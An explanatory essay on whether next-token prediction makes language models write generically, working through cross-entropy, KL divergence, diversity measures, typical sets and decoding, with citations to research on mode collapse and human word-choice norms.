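# Does Next-Token Prediction Make Language Models Generic?

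## The argument that predicting the next word makes writing generic

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many readers find their prose bland. A common explanation is that developers train a model to predict the next word, so it learns to favour likely words. Likely words are the ones everybody uses, so the model's prose mostly reflects what its training texts have in common.

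The journalist Max Read, in *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, calls this argument a "well-rehearsed account". Read finds it satisfying, partly because it is easy to follow, and thinks it may be true, but says nobody knows because nobody has really tried to make a model that is great at writing. Others are more certain, including a science-fiction writer, several computer scientists and a professor of engineering innovation, though they do not all mean the same thing by the argument.

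### How a language model produces text

A model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but in many other languages they are smaller. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of an Einstein paper whose German title has 12 words but 27 tokens, including three for *Energieinhalt* ("energy content").

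Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and together these form a probability distribution. After the words "so long and thanks for", the textbook's illustration gives "all" a probability of 44 percent, "the" 33 percent, "your" 15 percent and "that" 8 percent.

To produce text, a program has to pick one token from the distribution, a procedure researchers call decoding. The simplest kind, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, which here is "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The computer scientist David Poole, in *Why AI can't take over creative writing* (2025), compares it to drawing words from a hat that holds more copies of the more probable words. With the textbook's numbers, sampling would pick "all" 44 percent of the time. With either method, the program then adds the token to the text,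 computes a new distribution and picks again. After "all", for example, the probability of "the" rises to 77 percent.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of existing text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to give higher probabilities to the tokens that really came next. The penalty for a bad prediction is called cross-entropy. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens.

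Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a writer for The Argument typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small, old base model from OpenAI. GPT-2 didn't answer the question but continued the sentence with something about the first president "to resign under fire".

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a multi-stage process. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still trains on next-token prediction, but the text is example answers that developers have chosen. Preference training raises the probability of answers that people judge better, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

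### The case for the argument

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) give the most developed version of this argument in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*. They argue that language models produce kitsch and that their training makes this almost unavoidable. They use the philosopher Tomas Kulka's criteria, under which kitsch depicts an emotionally charged subject, makes it instantly recognisable to anyone, and adds little to what the viewer already felt about it. To be instantly recognisable, kitsch has to be competently made and follow conventions that other artists have established.

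Klinge and colleagues argue that next-token prediction makes a model's writing both competent and conventional. A model picks up grammar and coherence from the human writing it learns to predict. But the objective rewards it for predicting tokens that often follow the given context in the training data, and a stylistic invention rarely does, so the model learns conventional form. They apply the same reasoning to content. Love, family and nostalgia appear in far more texts than any one complicated feeling does, so the output tends towards what Kulka calls "stock emotions". They also quote the critic Clement Greenberg, who wrote in 1939 of the "lowest common denominators of experience". Their example is an AI-generated poem in the style of Lord Byron, about a woman with eyes like stars and a broken heart. It scans and rhymes well enough, but they find its imagery lifeless. They also tested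 the idea on readers of short stories, and the results depended on what each reader took "kitsch" to mean.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models write generically partly because their training data overrepresent some kinds of writing, but that the problem is also "inherent in the modeling objective itself". Next-token prediction, they write, favours high-probability continuations and smooths over outliers. They maintain that it remains the main influence on a model's behaviour even after instruction tuning and RLHF. Their argument needs this claim because few people chat with base models. They say the output drifts toward the norms of English-speaking, wealthier populations in the Global North, not toward a neutral centre. They expect this drift to reinforce itself as people who write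 with these models adopt their phrasing, making common expressions even more common.

The bluntest statement of this argument is in an essay on AI and creativity in the newsletter Attractor Basin. Its author writes that a model asked for a story produces the average of all the stories in its training data, with the most generic protagonist, plot and setting. The author's explanation is that a model learns by minimising loss, meaning its prediction error, and any departure from the average adds to the loss: "Average, to the model, is the same as correct." The author does not think this is always bad, since an average cookie recipe is probably perfectly good.

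Put together, these versions make a chain with four links:

1. Training rewards the model for predicting frequent continuations.
2. The model therefore outputs the most probable continuation.
3. The most probable continuation is the most generic one.
4. A more detailed prompt only yields the most generic text within narrower limits.

People who make this argument emphasize different parts of it, and some soften it. On the step from training to output, Klinge and colleagues argue that innovative outputs become unlikely, not that a model always produces the single most likely text. They add that such outputs can become impossible under decoding methods such as top-k sampling, which discards all but a fixed number of the most probable tokens before drawing one. Poole's version does not require the model to choose the most likely word. Poole argues that if the model draws each word at random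 according to its probability, it writes what "a random person" who had written the preceding text would write next, which most creative writers do not want.

People often assume without argument that probable writing is generic, because it feels obvious. *AI can't write good fiction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a piece of human flash fiction with the work of the model DeepSeek. It says the model hardly seems to be trying, because the pull of "the most obvious choice" is too strong.

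David Cropley, the professor of engineering innovation, has tried to put numbers on that pull. In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, Cropley starts from the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative product must be both effective (it suits its purpose) and novel. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the calculation with the sentence in the title. "Mat" completes it effectively and surprises nobody. "Growling cloud" would surprise everybody and make no sense. Cropley therefore treats novelty, for a language model, as whatever effectiveness leaves over. If effectiveness is E, on a scale from 0 to 1, then novelty is 1 − E, and creativity is the product of the two:

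creativity = E × (1 − E)

A very safe word choice, with effectiveness (E) at 0.9, and a wild one, with E at 0.1, both score 0.09. The score is the product of effectiveness and novelty (1 − E), and it peaks at 0.25 when E = 0.5. Human creators can score higher because nothing forces them to trade one quality for the other, so a masterpiece can be both highly novel and highly effective. Cropley matches the 0.25 to the boundary between amateur and professional work on an existing scale of human creativity. In a release from the University of South Australia (2025), he says that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original, whereas a language model "will always produce something average". Dolan notes that the calculation simplifies the trade-off between novelty and effectiveness to a straight line and assumes greedy decoding or simple sampling.

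The fourth link in the argument is a response to the objection that users can ask the model for something less ordinary. According to the Attractor Basin essay, each added detail improves the story, but whatever the user leaves open still comes out average.

### Four meanings of "generic"

The mean of a set of outcomes is different from the most likely outcome. The mean roll of a die, for example, is 3.5, which is not a possible roll. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing confuses the two when it says that language models tend to "regress to the mean" and explains this as a tendency towards the most statistically likely result. The same small mistake is common in this debate. "Generic", "average" and "bland" cover at least four separate properties, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

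An output can be generic because it is the *most frequent* one, meaning the most likely continuation of its prompt, which statisticians call the mode. This sense of "generic" is the closest to what Klinge and colleagues and Sourati and colleagues mean when they write about frequent or high-probability continuations.

Or it can be a *blend*, a mixture of all the training text in which individual writers' peculiarities have cancelled out. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the word this way in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, published in The New Yorker in August 2024. He points out that a short prompt for a ten-thousand-word story leaves the program to make almost every choice. It can take an average of the choices other writers have made, which Chiang equates with "the least interesting choices possible", or it can imitate a particular writer, which makes the story derivative.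 A blog post on Still Water takes up Chiang's point and goes further, claiming that to run a model is to average the results of its training. The post uses this to explain Google's notorious advice to glue cheese to a pizza, arguing that the average is nonsense when no good examples lie near it. A blend may therefore be something that hardly anyone would write, which makes it very different from the most frequent output. *LLMs and Literature* describes the "statistical average" view as common and disputes it.

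A third possibility is that the output is *repeated*, meaning that the model gives much the same thing when asked again. This is a property of a set of outputs, so no single text can be generic in this sense. Researchers call it low diversity or convergence. Read quotes examples from the writer Sam Kriss, who asked ChatGPT for different things and kept getting ghosts and quiet. A story about a party had a "soft hum of distant conversation" in it, and an essay about pebbles used the word "quiet" ten times in 759 words. Read comments that a single short answer reads smoothly and that the strangeness shows only in large amounts. Output can be repetitive without being typical of human writing, since people's essays about pebbles don't usually dwell on ghosts.

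Finally, "generic" can mean *middling* in quality, competent and forgettable. This is what "average" means in Cropley's ceiling and what "mid" means in Nathan Lambert's essay *Why AI writing is mid*, which Read quotes at length. But Lambert's explanation has little to do with next-token prediction. Lambert thinks companies don't train for fine prose because there isn't enough money in it.

The textbook's example separates all four senses. "So long and thanks for" usually ends with "all the fish", the title of a Douglas Adams novel and the dolphins' parting message to humanity in his *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* series. In the textbook's distribution, the most likely next token is "all", followed by "the", presumably because so many people have quoted the line. The ending is therefore generic in the sense of most frequent. It is not a blend, because one writer came up with it and others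 copy it word for word. It is not middling either, because people quote it for being funny. Whether it is repeated depends on the decoding. Greedy decoding always begins with "all the", while sampling from the textbook's numbers does so in about 34 percent of attempts (0.44 × 0.77).

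## What the training objective rewards

Training rewards a model for predicting frequent continuations, as the first step of the argument claims, but it also rewards the model for predicting infrequent ones. The model's score depends on how much probability it gave to the token that came next in the text, so an unusual continuation affects the score whenever it appears.

### Cross-entropy

Suppose the words "Time is a" appear many times in the training text. The next word is "river" in 60 percent of cases, "thief" in 25 percent and something else in 15 percent. (These are invented figures, and to keep the sums short, "something else" will count as a single token.)

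Each time the phrase occurs, the model pays a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A word with a probability of 100 percent costs nothing, one at 60 percent costs 0.51 nats, one at 25 percent costs 1.39 and one at 1 percent costs 4.61. As the probability approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. Cross-entropy is the average of these penalties. If p(x) is the true frequency of a continuation x, and q(x) is the model's probability for it, then

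cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

A model whose probabilities match the true frequencies scores 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.15 × 1.90, or about 0.94 nats. A model of the kind described in the argument, which puts 98 percent on "river" and 1 percent on each of the others, scores about 1.85 nats, which is nearly twice as bad.

The confident model's extra loss comes from the rarer endings. In 100 occurrences of the phrase, "river" follows 60 times, and each time the confident model's loss is about 0.49 nats lower than the matching model's, or 29 nats in all. In the other 40 cases its loss is about 3 nats higher each time, or 121 nats in all, about four times the reduction from "river". Even a model that had not learned which endings are more common, and gave each a third of the probability, would have a lower loss than the confident one.

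| "river" | "thief" | other | Cross-entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.94 | 0 |
| 65% | 22% | 13% | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | infinite |

The last column is the part of the loss that a model could avoid. Since log q(x) equals log p(x) minus log (p(x)/q(x)), the cross-entropy splits into two sums:

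−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data, which depends only on the text. In the example it is 0.94 nats. It is above zero because nobody can know in advance whether a writer will choose "river" or "thief". The second sum is the KL divergence, the extra loss that results when the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. It can't be negative, because the logarithm of any positive number is at most that number minus 1. The negative of the divergence, Σ p(x) log (q(x)/p(x)), is therefore at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is zero. The divergence is zero only when q equals p everywhere.

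The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, including those of rare continuations. If one writer in ten thousand continues "Time is a" with "landlord", the ideal model gives "landlord" a probability of one in ten thousand. Any departure from the true frequencies adds to the loss, including putting too much probability on "river". The Attractor Basin essay incorrectly says that any departure from the average adds to the loss.

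The same holds for whole documents, even though the model predicts one token at a time. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, the probability of "all the" after "so long and thanks for" is 0.44 × 0.77. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the penalties for a document's tokens add up to the penalty for the document. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) states as a lemma that the document's length times the next-token loss equals the entropy of the documents plus the KL divergence between the true documents and the model's. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore give the right probability to every complete essay as well as to every next word.

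### The mean, the mode and the whole distribution

Some kinds of training make a model output the average, but next-token prediction does not, because it penalises wrong answers differently.

One common penalty is squared error, the squared distance between a predicted number and the true one. The mean minimises it, so the best prediction for a die roll is 3.5. In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) trained neural networks to predict the next frames of a video. They point out that if a pixel has two equally likely values, squared error is lowest halfway between them, even when that halfway value hardly ever occurs. If a ball might roll left or right, the best frame has a faint ball in both places. Predictions trained this way are blurry, and they get blurrier the further ahead the network predicts.

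Zero-one loss is one for a wrong guess and zero for a right one, so always guessing the mode, the most probable continuation, minimises it on average. Guessing that "Time is a" continues with "river" every time would be right in 60 percent of cases, while drawing each guess at random from the true frequencies would be right in only 44.5 percent (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²). If developers trained language models with zero-one loss, the argument's second link, that the model outputs the most probable continuation, would follow directly from the first.

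Language models are trained with log loss, also called cross-entropy. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, so a model minimises it by matching the whole distribution of text. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that log loss is the usual choice for language because it is the only strictly proper rule that is also local, so it needs just the probability of the text that actually occurred. Other strictly proper rules need the full set of probabilities, which is impractical because there are far too many possible texts.

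Squaring does not itself cause the blur. The Brier score is also a squared error, but it measures the distance between the model's list of probabilities and the actual outcome (a 1 for the word that occurred and a 0 for every other word). It is strictly proper too, so minimising it recovers the whole distribution. There are too many possible texts to compute the score over whole texts, so Shao and colleagues applied it to one token at a time. Their models trained this way often translated and summarised better than those trained with log loss. The two losses have the same optimum, so such a difference can only arise because real models do not reach it.

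The video networks had to output a single picture, but a language model can output a score for each possible word. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, uses the example of a missing word that could be "lion" or "cheetah". A text model can give both words high scores and most other words low ones, so it doesn't have to blend the two animals into one answer. Nobody knows how to score every possible video frame this way, because there are infinitely many.

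The claim that "the model outputs the average" confuses these cases. It combines the mean, which squared error rewards, with the most likely word, which zero-one loss rewards, and attributes both to a loss that rewards neither. The confusion also appears in academic work. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, argue that generative models are inherently prone to "regression toward the mean". In their first test, ChatGPT predicted the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people from an American survey. Given only age, race and gender, it predicted essentially the same income for everyone with the same characteristics, so its predictions varied far less than the real incomes. But each request was for a single number, and a central number is a sensible answer even from a forecaster who knows the full spread of incomes.

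Xie and Xie's second test, which is closer to writing, had ChatGPT write scientific abstracts based on 2,000 real ones, given the subject, the title, a summary or the full abstract to polish. The less information it had, the more its abstracts resembled one another, and they came close to the diversity of the real ones only when it had the full abstract. This is decent evidence that ChatGPT's output converges, but it isn't evidence about the training loss, because post-training and decoding also affect the output. Xie and Xie describe training as approximating the observed distribution, and attribute part of the drop in variety to decoding, including temperature settings below 1.

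A model has a finite number of parameters and human life is endlessly varied, so the model has to treat different situations as alike. They blame the rest on this limit, but it doesn't make the output for a given prompt less varied. Suppose a small model can't tell physics textbooks from greeting cards, and that "Time is a" continues with "dimension" in the textbooks and "river" in the cards. Log loss is lowest when the model gives both words a share of the probability in both places. The model's output is then too varied within each kind of text and too similar across the two kinds. This is the closest log loss comes to producing a blend, but only the probabilities are blended, and each sample still continues with either "dimension" or "river".

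### How far the diversity can drift

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, so a model could still repeat itself more than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that there is a limit to how much more it can repeat itself when its loss is close to the minimum.

They measure diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same:

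C(p) = Σ p(x)²

For "Time is a", C is 0.445, which is the same sum as the success rate of random guessing above. Its inverse, about 2.2, is the effective number of choices: a little over two equally likely endings would collide just as often. To compare a model with the data, they divide one collision probability by the other:

R = C(model) / C(data)

R is 1 when the model is exactly as diverse as the data, above 1 when it repeats itself too much, and below 1 when it is too varied. The paper and many others call excessive repetition mode collapse. The model that gives "river" a 98 percent probability has a collision probability of 0.96 and an R of about 2.2. The model that gives each ending a one-third probability has an R of 0.75.

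Their main theorem limits the gap between the two collision probabilities:

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

The theorem follows from Pinsker's inequality. A collision is an event involving a pair of answers, so the gap is at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the data and the model give to any such event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this difference by the square root of half the KL divergence between their distributions over pairs. Because the two answers are independent, that divergence is twice the divergence for a single answer. The gap is therefore at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence, and it goes to zero as that divergence does. For the model in the table with 65, 22 and 13 percent, the KL divergence is 0.0054 nats, so the gap can be at most 0.073. The actual gap is 0.043.

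The theorem doesn't say which way an imperfect model will err. For that, Skobelev and colleagues imagine training the same model many times on different samples of the data and averaging the results. The average value of R − 1 is then the sum of three terms, divided by C(data):

variance + squared bias + 2 × (alignment of the bias with the data)

The variance term measures how much the trained models differ from one another, and it always pushes towards repetition. Suppose each model is trained on just five examples of "Time is a" and copies the frequencies in them. Averaged over many such models, "river" gets its correct probability of 60 percent. But one model's examples might contain "river" four times and "thief" once, so that model would give every other ending zero probability. The average collision probability is 0.556, so the average R is 1.25. Squared bias, which measures how far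 the average of all the models is from the truth, can also only push R up.

The alignment term raises R when the models on average put too much probability on continuations that are already common, and lowers it when they put too little there. If the term is negative enough to outweigh the other two, the models are too varied, as with the model that gives each ending a probability of one third. Finite data can therefore make a model too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

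Skobelev and colleagues tested this with two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew, training 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes in each language. In the first language, the models started from random settings and were far too varied, with an average R of about 0.24. With the least training data they remained too varied, but at most of the larger sample sizes they were too repetitive. In the second language, the researchers first trained the models to favour its 32 most common tokens, so they started with an R of about 5.2. The fitted models were too repetitive, mainly because of variance and squared bias. The alignment term never accounted for more than 31 percent of the excess. Too little data can therefore make models either too varied or too repetitive, but in these experiments it more often made them too repetitive. This supports the argument, although the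 cause is a shortage of data and not the objective.

The next experiment used answers from three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a respondent, with details such as decade or year, age, sex, place and education, and gave a question with lettered options. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the letters with the answers of real people in that group. If 70 percent of a group favours the death penalty and 30 percent opposes it, two random members agree 58 percent of the time. If a model always answers "favour", its answers match 100 percent of the time, so its R is about 1.7 (100/58).

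Three of the four models started out roughly like that, with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9. The results were worst on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. All four then underwent supervised fine-tuning on real answers with ordinary next-token loss. With few examples, Qwen3.5-2B got worse, reaching 2.2 on the General Social Survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys, and with the most data their medians were between 0.99 and 1.02.

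A model that swapped the probabilities of "river" and "thief" would be wrong but still have an R of exactly 1, so an R of 1 doesn't prove that a model has the right opinions. But Skobelev and colleagues also compared the answers themselves. The median share of probability on the wrong options fell from between 32 and 76 percent, depending on the model and survey, to between 6 and 11 percent after full fine-tuning. Diversity also came close to the human level when they compared the models with respondents whose answers weren't used in training.

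For longer outputs they turned to CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs are almost never identical, so the researchers scored how similar their structures were, ignoring things like variable names. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, and the two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to 1:

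| Model | Median R before | Median R after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |

The starting values for the Qwen models deserve some caution because the measure counts only valid Python, and just 13.5 percent of Qwen3.5-4B's initial output was valid. The models' default decoding settings also differed.

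More training with next-token loss brought three repetitive models back to the human level on the surveys, which should not have happened if the loss itself made output repetitive. This is the strongest evidence here against the first link. But the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and all had already been through post-training. The experiments show how next-token loss affects a finished assistant when the new text is human answers to a known kind of question, and they didn't test a base model fresh from pretraining.

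The theorem also becomes useless for long texts. The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum over its tokens, and the bound is informative only when that sum is below 1 nat. A model that diverges by just 0.01 nats per token reaches that limit after 100 tokens. The theorem therefore puts no limit on repetition in a short story. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can't explain their results on code.

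Variety at each token also doesn't determine how varied a whole document is. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) separates the two by averaging the model's probabilities over every position in a text. The collision probability of that average equals the average collision probability at single positions, minus a term for how much the probabilities vary from one position to the next. A program that could only recite one poem would have a collision probability of 1 at every token, even though the poem might use hundreds of different words.

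### Longer passages

Cao and Vempala prove a result that does cover longer passages. They ask whether any test could tell the model's writing from the training text, rather than counting collisions. Such a test, which they call a distinguisher, reads the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, and returns yes or no. It might check whether the passage is grammatical, whether a sum is correct, or whether the passage contains a phrase from a list of clichés.

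Suppose 20 percent of real hundred-token passages contain a cliché from some list, but 30 percent of the model's passages do. The model overuses those clichés, and correcting this would lower its loss. The correction multiplies the probability of every passage containing a listed cliché by a number slightly below 1, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. This brings the model's distribution closer to that of the training text. Cao and Vempala show that such a correction lowers the loss by at least a²/(4k) nats per token, where a is the difference between the two rates and k is the passage length in tokens. In this example, the reduction is at least 0.000025 nats per token.

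The paper also shows that a slightly larger network can carry out the correction. So if training a slightly larger network fails to lower the loss by that much, no such test can exist. Minimising the loss removes every detectable difference of this kind at once, so nobody has to know what the test would be, or even think of clichés. In the paper's procedure, a developer picks a network size at random from a suitable range, minimises the loss, and repeats this with a slightly larger network. With at least 90 percent probability, the improvement is too small to matter and the first network is large enough. The required network size grows moderately with k and doesn't depend on document length.

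If this applied to a real base model, it would rule out a large part of the argument. Blandness that a simple test can detect would appear in the model's samples about as often as in its training text. But the theorem has demanding assumptions:

- It covers recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. Current language models mostly use a different design, the transformer.
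- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. In practice developers use gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps and comes with no such guarantee.
- The tests must themselves be small enough to run on a network of limited size. A subtle judgement of literary quality might not qualify.
- The running time may grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable in some cases: it is easy to check a factorisation of a large number, but believed to be very hard to produce one.
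- They don't work out how much training data the procedure needs.

The theorem also concerns passages that continue documents from the training text. A chatbot prompt such as "write me a story" may be a rare beginning in that text, and the theorem implies little about what follows any one rare beginning.

### How close real models come

In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared people's word choices with the probabilities from Pythia base models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each of which at least 100 people had continued with a next word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answer was "hive", while the largest model tested ranked "swarm" first. The model gave a probability of only about 25 percent to words that about 75 percent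 of people chose. Its probabilities were too evenly spread, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Larger models came closer to the human rankings.

Part of this gap may not be an error. People filling in a blank probably give a more obvious word than writers use in real texts, and the models learned from real texts. But an older paper, *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024), also compared GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT with recorded human answers and found that none of them reproduced the variability of people's choices well.

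LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided the problem of not knowing the true probabilities. They trained one GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as a language in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence. Then they trained new models on a million sentences from that language. The new models gave too little probability to sentences they hadn't seen, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences.

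LeBrun and colleagues found that language models gave rare sentences too little probability. There is a simple reason to expect this, which is that each rare continuation has little effect on the training loss. If a model gives a one-in-ten-thousand continuation half the probability it deserves, its average loss rises by only about 0.00002 nats. Together, though, rare sentences make up a large share of any language, since people constantly write things that nobody has written before. The models had given the missing probability to garbled sentences rather than to the most common ones, so they allowed too much nonsense, which is a different fault from blandness. More training data reduced the problem without removing it, and the models were small by today's standards.

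The "true" distribution in all these theorems is only the distribution of whatever text the developers collected, so the theorems don't show that the text is interesting. If 60 percent of the people who write "Time is a" go on to "river", an optimal model writes "river" 60 percent of the time. If love and nostalgia fill the training text, as Klinge and colleagues say, they will fill the model's samples too. An optimal model would use clichés as often as its sources do, and the theorems don't show whether that is already too often. They also don't show whether a large base model that has finished pretraining is close enough to optimal for its metaphors to be as varied as people's. Only an experiment on real models can settle that.

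## Why one prompt has many acceptable continuations, dull and inventive

A model that matched its training text would be as varied as that text, but after some prompts the text varies very little. In *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) collected the one-word sentence endings that Jacobs and Grobol compared with Pythia's predictions. After "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94 percent of people wrote "sour". After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", only 43 percent wrote "hive", while 19 percent wrote "swarm", 9 percent wrote "bee", and a few people wrote "stinger" or "disease".

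The word "a" needs a noun eventually, and most nouns don't fit a sentence about bees. Every answer on the list is grammatically correct, but some are more interesting than others, since a man who hates bees and fears a disease belongs in a different story from one who fears a hive. Peelle and colleagues asked for the first word that came to mind, "not the most interesting response", so writers trying to be original would presumably have differed more.

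A word can also be likely in context without being common. "Hive" is fairly rare in English and is likely here only because of the bees. Jacobs and Grobol found almost no correlation (0.007) between people's answers and how common each word is in Wikipedia, and a weak one (0.19) for a Pythia model's probabilities. Stock phrases mattered more. The correlation with a score based on sequences of up to five words was 0.48 for the model's probabilities and 0.18 for people's answers. This partly supports the argument, although larger models depended less on such sequences than small ones.

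A request for a story leaves a choice like this at nearly every word. The probability of the whole text is again the product of its tokens' probabilities, a formula known as the chain rule:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so it shrinks quickly as the sentence gets longer. Suppose the most likely next word always has a probability of 40 percent. The most probable twenty-word sentence is then the one that uses the most likely word every time, but a model that samples each word from its predicted probabilities would write that sentence about once in 91 million attempts (0.4²⁰).

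### The likeliest text is not a typical one

The same thing happens with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss, but nobody would expect to see that sequence.

| Result of 100 tosses | Number of sequences | Probability of each | Probability of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
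| 100 heads | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 80 heads | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.001% |
| 60 heads | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 8.1% |

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and is tossed 100 times. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is 11 million times less likely than 100 heads in a row, but there are so many sequences with 60 heads that one of them turns up far more often. About 97 percent of the time, the 100 tosses produce between 50 and 70 heads.

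Information theorists call the sequences that normally turn up the typical set. The entropy of this coin, written H, is 0.97 bits per toss, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin. A sequence x of n tosses is in the typical set if

−(1/n) log₂ p(x) ≈ H

to within some small margin. The left side is the sequence's average surprise per toss. It is 0.97 for a sequence with 60 heads and 0.74 for 100 heads, so any margin below 0.23 excludes the likeliest sequence of all. As the number of tosses grows, the chance that a run falls inside the typical set approaches 100 percent. "Typical" does not mean "generic" here. A typical sequence contains the usual amount of surprise, which for this coin means about 40 tails.

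Words in a text depend on one another, unlike coin tosses, but *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudumbai and Bell, 2024) gives theoretical arguments that long texts from language models behave similarly. As a text gets longer, its average surprise per token approaches the average entropy of the distributions the tokens came from. A long sampled text will therefore almost certainly contain its share of less likely words, and one with only the most likely words would be as odd as 100 heads in a row.

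Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) provides numbers for a rough estimate of how many typical texts there are. Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave them the right letter whenever they missed. The person got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where, Shannon wrote, "the line of thought has more possibility of branching out". In "small oblong", for example, the person missed the "s" and the "m" but got "all", then missed "obl" but got "ong".

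In a later test, with 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 percent of the time. From the full record of guesses Shannon calculated an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. At 1 bit per letter, a passage of 100 letters has about 2¹⁰⁰ typical versions, or roughly 10³⁰. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of that length. The rules of English and the need to make sense remove practically all of them, and what remains is still far more than anyone could read. (Shannon's range gives anything from 10¹⁸ to 10³⁹.)

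### One dull reply and 980 specific ones

Suppose somebody asks, "What did you do at the weekend?" The reply "Not much" has a probability of 2 percent. The other 98 percent is split evenly among 980 specific replies, such as "I returned a library book from 1994", which have a probability of 0.1 percent each. These figures are invented.

With the same model, a program that always picks the most likely reply will answer "Not much" every time, while one that samples will give a specific reply 98 percent of the time. By the collision measure from the previous section, the effective number of choices is about 725 for sampling (1 / [0.02² + 980 × 0.001²]) and 1 for always picking the most likely reply.

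The dull reply is the most probable because it suits almost anyone and there are few ways to word it, while the probability of a specific reply is split among its paraphrases. The most probable text may therefore not express the most probable idea. If 300 of the 980 replies are different ways of saying "I cleaned the flat", then cleaning has 30 percent of the probability, fifteen times as much as "Not much", but no single sentence about cleaning is more probable than that reply.

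In this example, the most probable continuation is also the most generic, so the argument's third link holds. The second link, that the model outputs the most probable continuation, holds only if a program searches for that continuation.

### "I don't know"

In the mid-2010s, dialogue researchers tried to find the likeliest reply to a given line. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. They chose its replies by beam search, which builds many candidate replies in parallel, word by word, and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. They kept 200, which makes the search thorough.

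A model trained on film dialogue ranked "I don't know." as the top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" It ranked more sensible answers, such as "My name is Robert" and "Twenty-five", lower. "My name is John" scored almost the same as "My name is Robert", presumably because the model split the probability among all the names in the films.

Only 0.45 percent of the training sentences contain "I don't know". Li and colleagues call this a high rate for such varied text, and it was enough to rank the phrase above any specific line. On their film test data, "I don't know" and three other stock replies made up 32 percent of the system's output.

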